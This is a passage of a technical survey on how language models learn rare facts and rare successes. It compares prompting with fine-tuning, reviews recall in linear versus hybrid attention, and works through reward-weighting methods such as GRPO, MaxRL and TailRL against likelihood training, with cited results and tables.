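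### Fine-tuning on new facts or putting them in the prompt

A developer with a pretrained model and some new documents can either fine-tune the model on them or place them in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. One data set described fictional celebrities, stating for example that Daphne Barrington had directed "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model was given the description and had to choose the right name out of four.

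The model was almost always right when the whole data set was in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing. The training data also included other celebrities whose descriptions came before their names, so the model had learned to produce those names after a description and was more likely to choose them. Fine-tuning on a sentence that starts with Barrington's name makes the film more probable after the name, but it doesn't train the model to produce the name after the film. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it in either direction through attention.

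The prompt was also better for drawing conclusions from pairs of statements, and for questions about an invented world of 110 categories of animals and objects, where every noun, verb and adjective was a nonsense word. The test closest to learning a rare item used categories about which the documents stated only one fact, the larger category each belonged to. For example, if gruds are abmes and abmes are warm-blooded, then gruds are warm-blooded. These questions were hard for the model, and having the documents in the prompt barely helped.

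The prompt's advantage had other limits. On some tests, a smaller version of the model did worse with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the large model much worse at using the prompt. A truly new name may therefore be harder to use than a familiar-sounding one, even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models and did not include newer models that reason at length before answering.

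They also combined the two methods by having a model read the documents in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and logical consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data often did better than the prompt alone. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that rewording biographies made the facts in them usable, and here a language model wrote the rewordings.

Neither the weights nor the prompt is better for every kind of generalisation. In experiments by Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, small transformers applied a rule more consistently when the examples were in the weights. This seems to conflict with the results above, but their task was to ignore an irrelevant feature after many examples, while the task above was to use a statement in an order that never occurred in training.

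### How many examples in the prompt

One sentence in the prompt may be enough to convey a fact, but a new category or language usually takes more. *Seeing the Unseen (2026)*, a study of detecting illicit advertising, found that language models needed only about 16 to 32 examples to sort messages into two classes, but more to sort them into many.

Examples drawn at random from long-tailed data also leave out much of the tail. In a Zipfian distribution of 50 items with α = 1, the rarest makes up 0.44% of draws, so a prompt with 100 random examples has a 64% chance of omitting it. *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA (2026)* describes a simple remedy, which is to include one or three examples of every event type in the prompt. Because space in the prompt is limited, more examples of each type leave room for fewer types.

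Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) tested how much a large number of examples improves translation into little-documented languages. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, they gave models up to 1,000 translated sentences in each of ten languages, including Efik, Oro and Ladin. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters and words it shared with a reference translation. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score for translating from English. The random examples were the same kind of text as the test sentences, and the English side of the retrieved ones shared the most distinctive words with the sentence to translate.

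| Examples in the prompt | Chosen at random | Retrieved for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

With random examples, each doubling of the number of examples added about one point. Fifty retrieved examples worked as well as 250 random ones. At 1,000 examples the difference disappeared, perhaps because the pool held only 1,012 sentences and both methods were using nearly all of it. Some languages gained much more than the average. For example, the score for Oro, a Nigerian language, rose from 23.3 with five random examples to 42.9 with 1,000.

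Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, an open model, on all 1,012 Efik sentences. With no examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 27.3, slightly below the original model's 28.4 with 25 retrieved examples. Adding 250 examples to the prompt raised the fine-tuned model's score to 30.1, although it had already trained on those sentences. Fine-tuning had evidently left some of their information out of the weights, or stored it in a form the model could not easily use.

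Adding more examples to the prompt does not always help. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) filled prompts with up to a million tokens of Javanese or Sundanese. Translation quality improved at first but levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. It fell when the prompt took up more than about half of the context window, sometimes below the score with no examples. One possible explanation is that attention is spread too thinly over the examples.

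Several differences could explain why Lu and colleagues saw steadier gains. Their best results came from large commercial models, and open models in their study sometimes failed with 500 or 1,000 examples. Salim and colleagues used two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A thousand sentence pairs also contain far fewer than a million tokens. Lu and colleagues took their examples from the same kind of text as the test. When they instead used Bible verses as examples for translating encyclopedia sentences, the scores levelled off or fell as they added more. For a rare language or class, a few dozen well-chosen examples are therefore safer than a full context window.

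### Finding one item in a long context

A rare item in the prompt is only useful if the network can find it again. Attention keeps vectors for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the prompt. Some newer architectures save memory and computation by compressing everything they have read into a state of fixed size. They include state-space models, such as Mamba, and linear attention, which in its simplest form works like this:

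new state = old state + key × value

output = state × query

For every token, the network computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which is the content to return. It multiplies the two to produce a grid of numbers and adds that grid to the state. A later query that resembles the key retrieves the value. Because the state stays the same size, the keys begin to overlap as the network adds more items, and a query returns a mixture of values. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning (2026)* cites results that a recurrent model needs memory that grows at least in proportion to N to recall N items exactly.

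Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much this matters in ordinary text. They trained models with about 340 million parameters that differed mainly in whether they used standard attention or one of four kinds of linear attention. They looked at rare words that appeared twice in the same document. For example, if "Dr Okonkwo" appears early on, a later "Dr" is a strong cue for the name, but the model has no such cue if the name next appears after "thanked".

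The linear models predicted most tokens about as well as standard attention. The gap was largest when a rare word reappeared after the same preceding word, at least 512 tokens later. The linear models' loss was then 0.52 to 0.85 higher, so they typically gave the correct word only about 40 to 60% of the probability that standard attention gave it. When a different word came before the rare word, the gap was at most 0.20. This weakness barely affects the average loss, because rare word pairs that repeat within a document account for only 1.7% of tokens.

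The difference between standard attention and linear models also looked much smaller on ordinary questions. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document with a different one, so that a model could give the new answer only by using the document. On the usual question, standard attention gave the new answer 16% of the time and the best linear model 14%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, they gave it 74% and 60% of the time.

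The size of the state was not the main limit in these models. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single linear layer only to recall random pairs, with a state the same size as one layer's in their language models, and it recalled between 3,000 and 3,450 of 4,096 pairs. This kind of recall seldom helps predict ordinary text, so the language models had probably learned it poorly, as they do other rare tasks. In the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from earlier text. These changes together closed the gap with standard attention on distant word pairs but made general prediction slightly worse.

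Another solution is to combine linear and standard attention layers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention (2025)*, recall improved as the share of standard attention layers rose, while general language performance stayed about the same. Most of the hybrids with three linear layers for every standard attention layer recalled about as well as a model with only standard attention. Qwen3.5, a recent open model, uses the same ratio.

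Hybrid models seem to recall items mostly through their attention layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models (2026)* describes an experiment in which hybrids read a text and then answered a question with only one of their two memories intact, either the attention layers' stored vectors or the recurrent state. The paper concludes that the models cannot look up particular items in the recurrent state.

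A hybrid can still be the better model overall. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which has closely matched training data and methods. The hybrid gave the correct word about 4% more probability on nouns, verbs and other content words, and about 2% more on function words such as "of" and "the". It was also better at tracking which person had which role. Its advantage almost disappeared on long phrases repeated from earlier in the text, where a model can predict the next word by copying. In smaller test models, a purely recurrent network was worse at this kind of copying than models with attention.

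## How a reward objective weighs rare cases differently from a likelihood objective

When a language model learns to predict text, the data supplies the right answer every time, however low a probability the model gave it. An agent that learns by reward has to produce a right answer itself before it can learn from one.

Suppose an attempt at a problem earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The pass rate, p, is the probability that one sampled attempt succeeds, so it equals the expected reward. A reward objective raises p, while a likelihood objective raises ln p. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two gradients:

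reward gradient = gradient of p

likelihood gradient = gradient of ln p = (1/p) × gradient of p

On a single problem, the gradients of the reward and likelihood objectives point in the same direction and differ only in size. But training adds up the gradients of many problems, so their sizes determine which problems change the network most.

The simplest example is a network with one adjustable number z, called a logit, which sets the pass rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The reward objective maximizes p, whose slope with respect to z is p(1 − p), while the likelihood objective maximizes ln p, whose slope is 1 − p. At p = 0.5, these slopes are 0.25 and 0.5. At p = 0.001, they are about 0.001 and 0.999, a thousandfold difference. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, the likelihood objective takes about 80 steps to raise p from 0.001 to 0.5. The reward objective takes about 10,000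 steps, and about 9,000 of them are spent raising p from 0.001 to 0.01.

### Two kinds of rarity multiply

An agent can see few successes because a situation is rare or because its attempts there usually fail. If a warehouse robot meets a jammed door in one episode in 1,000, and one attempt in 100 opens it, only one episode in 100,000 contains a success. A network trained on demonstrations would be shown a correct response every time the door jammed, a hundred times as often.

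With f for the frequency of the situation, and the single logit from before, its contribution to the average gradient is

likelihood: f × (1 − p)

reward: f × p × (1 − p)

Replacing p with ln p in the objective removes the extra factor of p but leaves f unchanged. Developers training a language model on mathematics problems can set f because they choose the problems. In a simulated world, f depends on the environment and on where the agent's policy takes it.

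### GRPO and MaxRL

A model that writes out its reasoning can reach the right answer in an enormous number of ways, and p is their total probability. That sum has too many terms to compute, so training programs estimate the gradient from samples. They draw several attempts at a problem, give each a weight called its advantage, and multiply the gradient of each attempt's log-probability by that weight.

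Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds. Plain reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average reward, 1/16, from each reward, which gives the success an advantage of 0.94. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, also divides by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards, 0.24, which raises the advantage to 3.9. MaxRL, the method that Tajwar and colleagues propose, divides by the average reward instead, which raises it to 15.

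They chose this division because the likelihood gradient equals the average gradient over successful attempts alone. A program can estimate it by adding up the gradients of the successes and dividing by the number of successes, where plain reinforcement learning would divide by the number of attempts. If all N attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N, there is nothing to average and the update is zero. The average weight on the gradient of p is therefore

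MaxRL weight = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

With one attempt, this weight equals 1, as in plain reinforcement learning, and it approaches 1/p as the number of attempts grows. Extra attempts therefore bring MaxRL closer to the likelihood objective, whereas in plain reinforcement learning they only make the estimate less noisy.

The same result follows from writing the likelihood gradient as a series. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and

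gradient of ln p = gradient of pass@1 + 1/2 × gradient of pass@2 + 1/3 × gradient of pass@3 + …

Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, and MaxRL with N attempts keeps the first N. The later terms matter most when successes are rare.

With unlimited attempts, GRPO's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table shows the values of these formulas at several pass rates, along with GRPO's average weight with 16 attempts.

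| Pass rate | Plain reinforcement learning | GRPO, unlimited attempts | GRPO, 16 attempts | MaxRL, 16 attempts | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 32 | 3.9 | 16 | 1,000 |

At p = 0.01, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success (0.99^16 = 0.85). GRPO's formula gives a weight of 10, but with 16 attempts the average is only 3.7. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is at least 0.24 in any group with both successes and failures, while the true value is 0.1. MaxRL's weight is 15, also far below maximum likelihood's 100. The version that Tajwar and colleagues used in practice skips groups with no success, which lowers the weight to about 14. At p = 0.001, MaxRL would need about 2,300 attempts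 per problem to reach 90% of the likelihood weight.

GRPO also raises the weight of problems that the model nearly always solves. MaxRL and maximum likelihood do not.

### Training one classifier under each objective

Tajwar and colleagues compared the objectives by training the same convolutional network on ImageNet with each one. For the reward objectives, the network sampled class labels for each photograph and received a reward of 1 for each correct label. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, the untrained network's pass rate was about 0.1%.

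Training on the given labels with a likelihood objective improved the network steadily. Plain reinforcement learning made almost no progress, even with a very large number of attempts per photograph. After 1,500 steps, its pass rate on a sample of photographs was still below 0.3%. GRPO did better with more attempts but remained behind likelihood training. MaxRL came close to it with 1,024 or more attempts per photograph. At the start of training, 1,024 attempts have a 64% chance of including the right label, while 16 have less than a 2% chance.

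This experiment tests the objective more cleanly than Chan and colleagues' comparison of an agent with a classifier, which also changed the data. It shows that a network can learn from rewards nearly everything it would learn from labels, though this took about a thousand guesses per photograph. The classes were about equally common, so only success was rare, and the experiment doesn't show how each objective would treat rare classes.

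Plain reinforcement learning may also have failed partly because its steps were too small. When no group contains more than one success, its updates differ from MaxRL's only by a constant factor. Tajwar and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum and tried learning rates up to ten times the usual one, too small an increase to make up for gradients hundreds of times smaller. Adam, which enlarges small gradients, might have let the network start learning. They note that the failure may be specific to training from scratch, since plain reinforcement learning produces usable gradients in a pretrained model.

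### Mazes and mathematics problems

Tajwar and colleagues had no likelihood objective to compare against in their next experiment. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to write out routes through mazes, first briefly on example routes so that it would sometimes succeed, and then by reward on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat plain reinforcement learning with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

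They also trained a language model with 360 million parameters for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in that experiment and in a longer maze run, both with 128 training attempts per problem. The PKPO method maximises pass@k for a chosen k, here 16.

| Method | Mazes, 1 attempt | Mazes, 256 attempts | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 1,024 attempts |
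|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, the methods performed similarly with one attempt per problem but very differently with 1,024. GRPO had pushed most training problems to a pass rate near 0 or near 1, so further attempts at a test problem seldom helped. MaxRL left many training problems with pass rates in between. It also beat PKPO at 16 attempts, although PKPO was trained to maximise success within 16 attempts.

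The larger models were Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each. On four test sets, MaxRL did about as well as GRPO or better with one attempt per problem, and clearly better with many. With a perfect checker to pick out the right answers at test time, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19 times fewer attempts to match GRPO. MaxRL therefore has an advantage even with 16 attempts per problem during training, when it is still far from maximum likelihood on hard problems.

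### Why rare correct solutions disappear

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at problems it used to solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did.

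This can happen because gains on easier problems can outweigh losses on hard ones in the average pass rate. Suppose training raises one problem's pass rate from 0.4 to 0.9 and lowers another's from 0.02 to 0.0002. The average rises from 21% to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts falls from 99% to 5%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they looked at individual problems. After training, more problems had pass rates near 1, and more had no successes. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 42% while pass@256 kept falling.

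Lucky guesses do not explain the original models' results. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the original model's right answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Less varied output does not fully explain the trained models' shortfall either, since it remained when the researchers sampled from them more randomly.

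A small weight explains why a hard problem gains little, but not why its pass rate falls. Interference from easier problems is a likely cause. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that gradients from problems of different difficulty conflict when language models train by reward. The process resembles the update-and-forget cycle that Huang and colleagues found in small models, but in reinforcement learning a drop in the pass rate can lead to further drops because it makes the next success rarer. A rare example in a text corpus, by contrast, keeps appearing at the same rate however badly the model predicts it. With 16 attempts per visit, a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 produces a success about once in seven visits, and one with a pass rate of 0.001 about once in 63.

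Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning raises the probability of solutions the model already had but adds no new ones. They compared six algorithms and found only small differences. But none of the six favours hard problems as strongly as MaxRL, which raised pass@k above the original model's in seven of eight comparisons on the Qwen3 models. Tajwar and colleagues also gave three versions of Qwen3 4B 4,096 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The original model and the GRPO-trained one each solved 23, with GRPO training gaining one problem and losing another. The MaxRL-trained model solved 27, including every problem the other two had solved. Only this model solved the remaining three, with 15 correct attempts in about 12,000, and the original model gave those 15 solutions very low probabilities. Thirty problems are a small sample, but the result contradicts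 the idea that training by reward can never extend what a model can solve. Tajwar and colleagues cite other work in which pass@k rose, particularly on tasks that are rare in pretraining data.

Decugis and colleagues found further evidence that the weighting matters. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to fix faults in real software and measured how quickly the share of unsolved tasks shrank with more attempts. Before this training, ten times as many attempts cut that share to about 41% of its previous size. After training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, they cut it only to 46%. Two weightings that favour hard problems, one of them MaxRL, roughly preserved the original rate.

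In the same experiment, the weight on any one problem can explain only part of the improvement. The average pass rate rose from 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks the model had never trained on, and from 0.44 to 0.74 on the training tasks. Most of the improvement on a given task therefore came from training on others. An agent could get better at a rare situation in which it has never succeeded if that situation needs the same skills as common ones.

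*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), another reply to Yue and colleagues, uses a teacher to supply the missing successes. The method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model the teacher's guidance on them, and then trains it by reward. The paper reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. This is compatible with the original finding, since Yue and colleagues had also seen a model solve more problems after it trained on a stronger model's solutions.

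### Rewards with more than two values

Many agents earn graded rewards, such as for getting closer to a goal or finishing faster. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to such rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, it treats every threshold t as a separate test, which an attempt passes if its reward is above t. Expected reward is the average probability of passing over all thresholds. The paper's method, TailRL, maximises the average of the logarithm of that probability, which gives more weight to thresholds the policy rarely passes. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, TailRL is the same as MaxRL.

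In practice, the attempts that pass a threshold share the credit for it equally. Suppose four attempts earn 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. All four pass the thresholds below 0.2, so each gets 0.2/4 = 0.05. Two pass the thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, and each gets another 0.15. Only the best attempt passes the rest, and it gets the full 0.5. The training program then subtracts the average credit, 0.25, and adds up the weighted gradients. Plain reinforcement learning subtracts the average reward, 0.475, and averages the weighted gradients, so its advantages are divided by 4 in the table to put both methods on the same scale.

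| Reward | Plain reinforcement learning: (reward − 0.475) / 4 | TailRL: credit − 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | +0.13 | +0.45 |

Plain reinforcement learning makes the middling attempt slightly more probable, while TailRL makes it less probable.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to make computer programs run faster. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and, for a correct one, its speed relative to the original, so copying the original was a safe way to get a reward of 1. At the start, 74% of attempts were incorrect, 24% were correct but no faster, and 2% were correct and faster. With GRPO and with RLOO, a form of plain reinforcement learning, the model learned to copy. Over 98% of its attempts were correct, but even the best of 1,024 was no faster than the original. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 was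 7.7 times as fast on average.

A maze experiment compared GRPO, RLOO and TailRL from starting policies with different success rates. Varying the amount of initial training on example routes produced policies that found a shortest path in anywhere from 1% to 0.01% of attempts. All three methods learned about equally well from the better starting policies. From the worst ones, only TailRL learned reliably, even though GRPO and RLOO got partial credit for ending closer to the goal.

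On a task where a model had to click the right place on a screen, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with one attempt, so an application that allows only one click would gain little from TailRL. But when more attempts were allowed, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed 4 to match what RLOO achieved with 1,024.

### What it costs to weight rare successes heavily

One success among 16 attempts is weak evidence about what works, since the attempt may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to most of what it did. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) calculates how much noise this adds. MaxRL makes the update from the successful attempt 16 times as large as in plain reinforcement learning, which multiplies its variance by 256. Zheng considers weights of the form 1/p^γ, where p is the problem's pass rate, γ = 0 gives plain reinforcement learning and γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood. The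 best γ is not always 1. It depends on the noise, on how easily training can change each problem's pass rate, and on whether the final test allows one attempt or many.

Experiments with language models also favour an intermediate emphasis on hard problems. On competitive programming, Decugis and colleagues got the best pass@100 from weightings that put the most emphasis on problems with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.4. Plain reinforcement learning puts the most emphasis on problems with a pass rate of 0.5, while MaxRL, with enough attempts, emphasises problems more the lower their pass rate. The researchers argue that the best emphasis changes during training, because many of the problems still unsolved near the end are faulty or too hard for the model. Their method, FADE, uses the model's average pass rate to shift the emphasis from hard problems early in training to easier ones later. At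 every number of attempts, it outperformed the best fixed weightings they tried.

We can't tell from a low pass rate whether a problem is hard, impossible or wrongly marked. Feldman's learner similarly can't tell which of the kinds of example it has seen once will matter later. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers in the training data rose, with a measurable loss at 20 to 30%. Giving heavy weight to problems with low pass rates could make this worse, because a model that reasons well will seldom produce a wrong reference answer, and MaxRL would strongly reinforce the few attempts that do.

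Favouring hard problems can also slow early progress. On GSM8K, GRPO reached its best single-attempt score after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30. In the program-speed experiment, TailRL produced more incorrect programs than GRPO, because it kept trying risky changes. That is acceptable if a test can reject the failures, but it is a bigger problem for a robot, which may get only one attempt.

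None of these weightings helps when every attempt fails, because the update is then zero. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 16 attempts per visit would produce a success about once in 62,500 visits. Training on a single worked solution with a likelihood objective would give the model something to learn from on the first visit.

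## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared in language models

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on worked solutions, and developers often follow it with reinforcement learning. Both methods can start from the same network, so a comparison between them can use the same architecture, but the source of the answers the model learns from still differs.

### A card game with changed rules

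*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on cases that training did not include. In one card game, a model has to make 24 from the values of four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt gave the new values. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is right under the training rule and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 is right under the new one, so a model that has only learned that a king counts as 10 will fail the test.

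In a second task, the model followed instructions for navigating city streets. It chose compass directions such as "north" in training and had to choose turns such as "left" in the test.

Chu and colleagues first gave Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, some supervised fine-tuning. They then continued training with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, measured as the percentage of hands solved in the card game and the percentage of single steps chosen correctly in navigation.

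| Task | Starting point | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More supervised fine-tuning made the model worse under the new rules in every case. Reinforcement learning made it better, though the model still failed about 85% of the card hands. The methods also differed when only the appearance changed. After training on black suits, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%.

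Reinforcement learning depended on the fine-tuning that came before it. Without any, the model rambled, the scoring program could not find an answer to reward, and every run failed. With too much, the model learned to apply only the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this. Reinforcement learning also helped much more when the model could try again after feedback from a checking program. It improved accuracy under the new card rule by 6.0 percentage points with up to ten tries, but by only 0.5 with one.

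### Narrow prompts and missing reasoning

The fine-tuned models may have known how to play but ignored the new instructions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this with a control in which the prompt stated new rules but the scoring followed the old ones. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, they renamed the four moves. After fine-tuning on answers alone, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and none with renamed moves. It scored 93% in the control, so it was still solving the puzzles but using the old names.

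The training prompts had always used the same names for the moves, so the model could learn to solve the puzzles without using that part of the prompt. When Lin and colleagues gave the moves new random names in every training example, the model solved 84 to 92% of puzzles with names that were not in its training data.

Varied prompts were not enough for the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, which also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10. The table shows the percentage of hands the Qwen model solved under that rule and the percentage of the hardest Sokoban puzzles it solved. Those puzzles had a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

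| Training | Card game, new rule | Hardest Sokoban puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 6 | 19 |
| Bare answers, varied prompts | 7 | 9 |
| Answers with reasoning steps | 86 | 28 |
| Answers with reasoning steps, varied prompts | 89 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80 | 10 |

A likelihood objective can therefore teach a skill that carries over to new rules. But Lin and colleagues took the reasoning steps from a model they had already trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and kept only its correct answers, so their supervised model did not have to discover the reasoning itself. The reinforcement-learning baseline was also weak in places. On ordinary Sokoban puzzles, a Llama model scored only 43% with reinforcement learning, compared with 99% with supervised fine-tuning on varied prompts and reasoning steps.

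### The choice of checkpoint

Chu and colleagues compared the methods from one starting point in each task. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), where OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training cases, Jin, Luan and colleagues repeated the card game but tested many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined, while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) had reported a similar early peak.

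Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy but seldom exceeded the earlier peak. In a set of runs with a Qwen model, the best accuracy under the new rule was 19.7% both before reinforcement learning (at checkpoint 100) and after it (starting from checkpoint 800). The test had only 234 hands, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

The early peak is hard to use in practice because it doesn't appear in the training loss or in the test loss under the original rule. A developer would need test cases with changed rules to know when to stop. Reinforcement learning can recover some of the lost performance without such cases if it starts from a suitable checkpoint. In the Llama runs, it helped only from checkpoints where the model solved roughly 40 to 80% of hands under the training rule. Jin and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning needs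 a balance of successes and failures.

They also suggest that rewards help because many hands have several correct formulas. The training data shows only one, so supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of that formula and lowers that of the others, while reinforcement learning rewards any formula that works.

### Matching the number of attempts

Most comparisons also give reinforcement learning more examples. If a model makes eight attempts at each problem, it learns from eight times as many answers as a model fine-tuned on one solution per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve kinds of task outside mathematics, such as science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, while supervised fine-tuning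 on one correct solution per problem produced a lower average.

Supervised fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had produced during reinforcement learning, performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning. It performed equally well when Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number of attempts made during reinforcement learning. The incorrect attempts may have helped because they contained some correct steps. Fine-tuning on a data set of the same size, with 90% of the answers from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model, gave better results than reinforcement learning.

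Part of the original gap may have come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model fine-tuned on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about ten times as much, so many of its answers were probably in a format the scoring program could not read.

To look for rare problem-solving methods, Hou and colleagues also used another language model to label the method or methods in each solution. The labels covered 138 methods, a few common and many rare. With more solutions per problem, the data included more of the rare methods, and the fine-tuned models used those methods more often on questions outside mathematics. However, the researchers did not vary the number of rare methods separately from the amount of data, so the extra solutions could have helped in other ways.

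They support the idea with a theorem about a simplified transformer, for questions with K correct methods each. Supervised training handles new cases of a method that makes up at least 1/log K of the examples, but gets at most half of them right if the method makes up 1/K or less. Reinforcement learning handles every method. The proof assumes that the untrained network favours no method over another and that reinforcement learning uses the exact expected reward. In practice, reinforcement learning relies on a limited number of attempts, which may not include a rare method, and Yue and colleagues found that it can lose rare solutions.

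The amount and variety of data thus explain much of the advantage that Chu and colleagues attributed to the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to data, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow it in models that handle images. But reinforcement learning produces varied, checked attempts during training, and the supervised models that performed best against it learned largely from the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

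### Training on a single problem

Reinforcement learning can also work with very few training problems. Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* that training on a single problem could improve a model's reasoning as much as training on thousands. The model kept improving on other problems after it had mastered the training problem, and some of the gains carried over to other subjects.

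The model attempts the same problem many times, and each attempt can take a different route. It therefore trains on many of its own answers to one question, rather than learning from a single exposure.

One question also seems unlikely to teach the mathematics needed for thousands of others. The reward shows only whether an attempt reached the right answer. It can make checking a result or working step by step more probable if the model already does so sometimes, but it cannot supply a theorem the model has never encountered. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already present in the original model and that training brought it out. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that original models can solve many hard problems given enough attempts.

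"Bringing out" an ability may still involve learning something, such as when to use a method or how to combine two familiar ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using a task that pretraining could not have covered. In Huang and colleagues' comparison task, 100 tokens had secret values. Reinforcement learning on one pair of tokens could at best teach a model which of those two is smaller, because the pair carries no information about the other 98. A rare fact is more like a secret value than a reasoning habit, so success with one mathematics problem is little reason to expect that reinforcement learning could teach a fact from one example.

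### Forgetting old tasks

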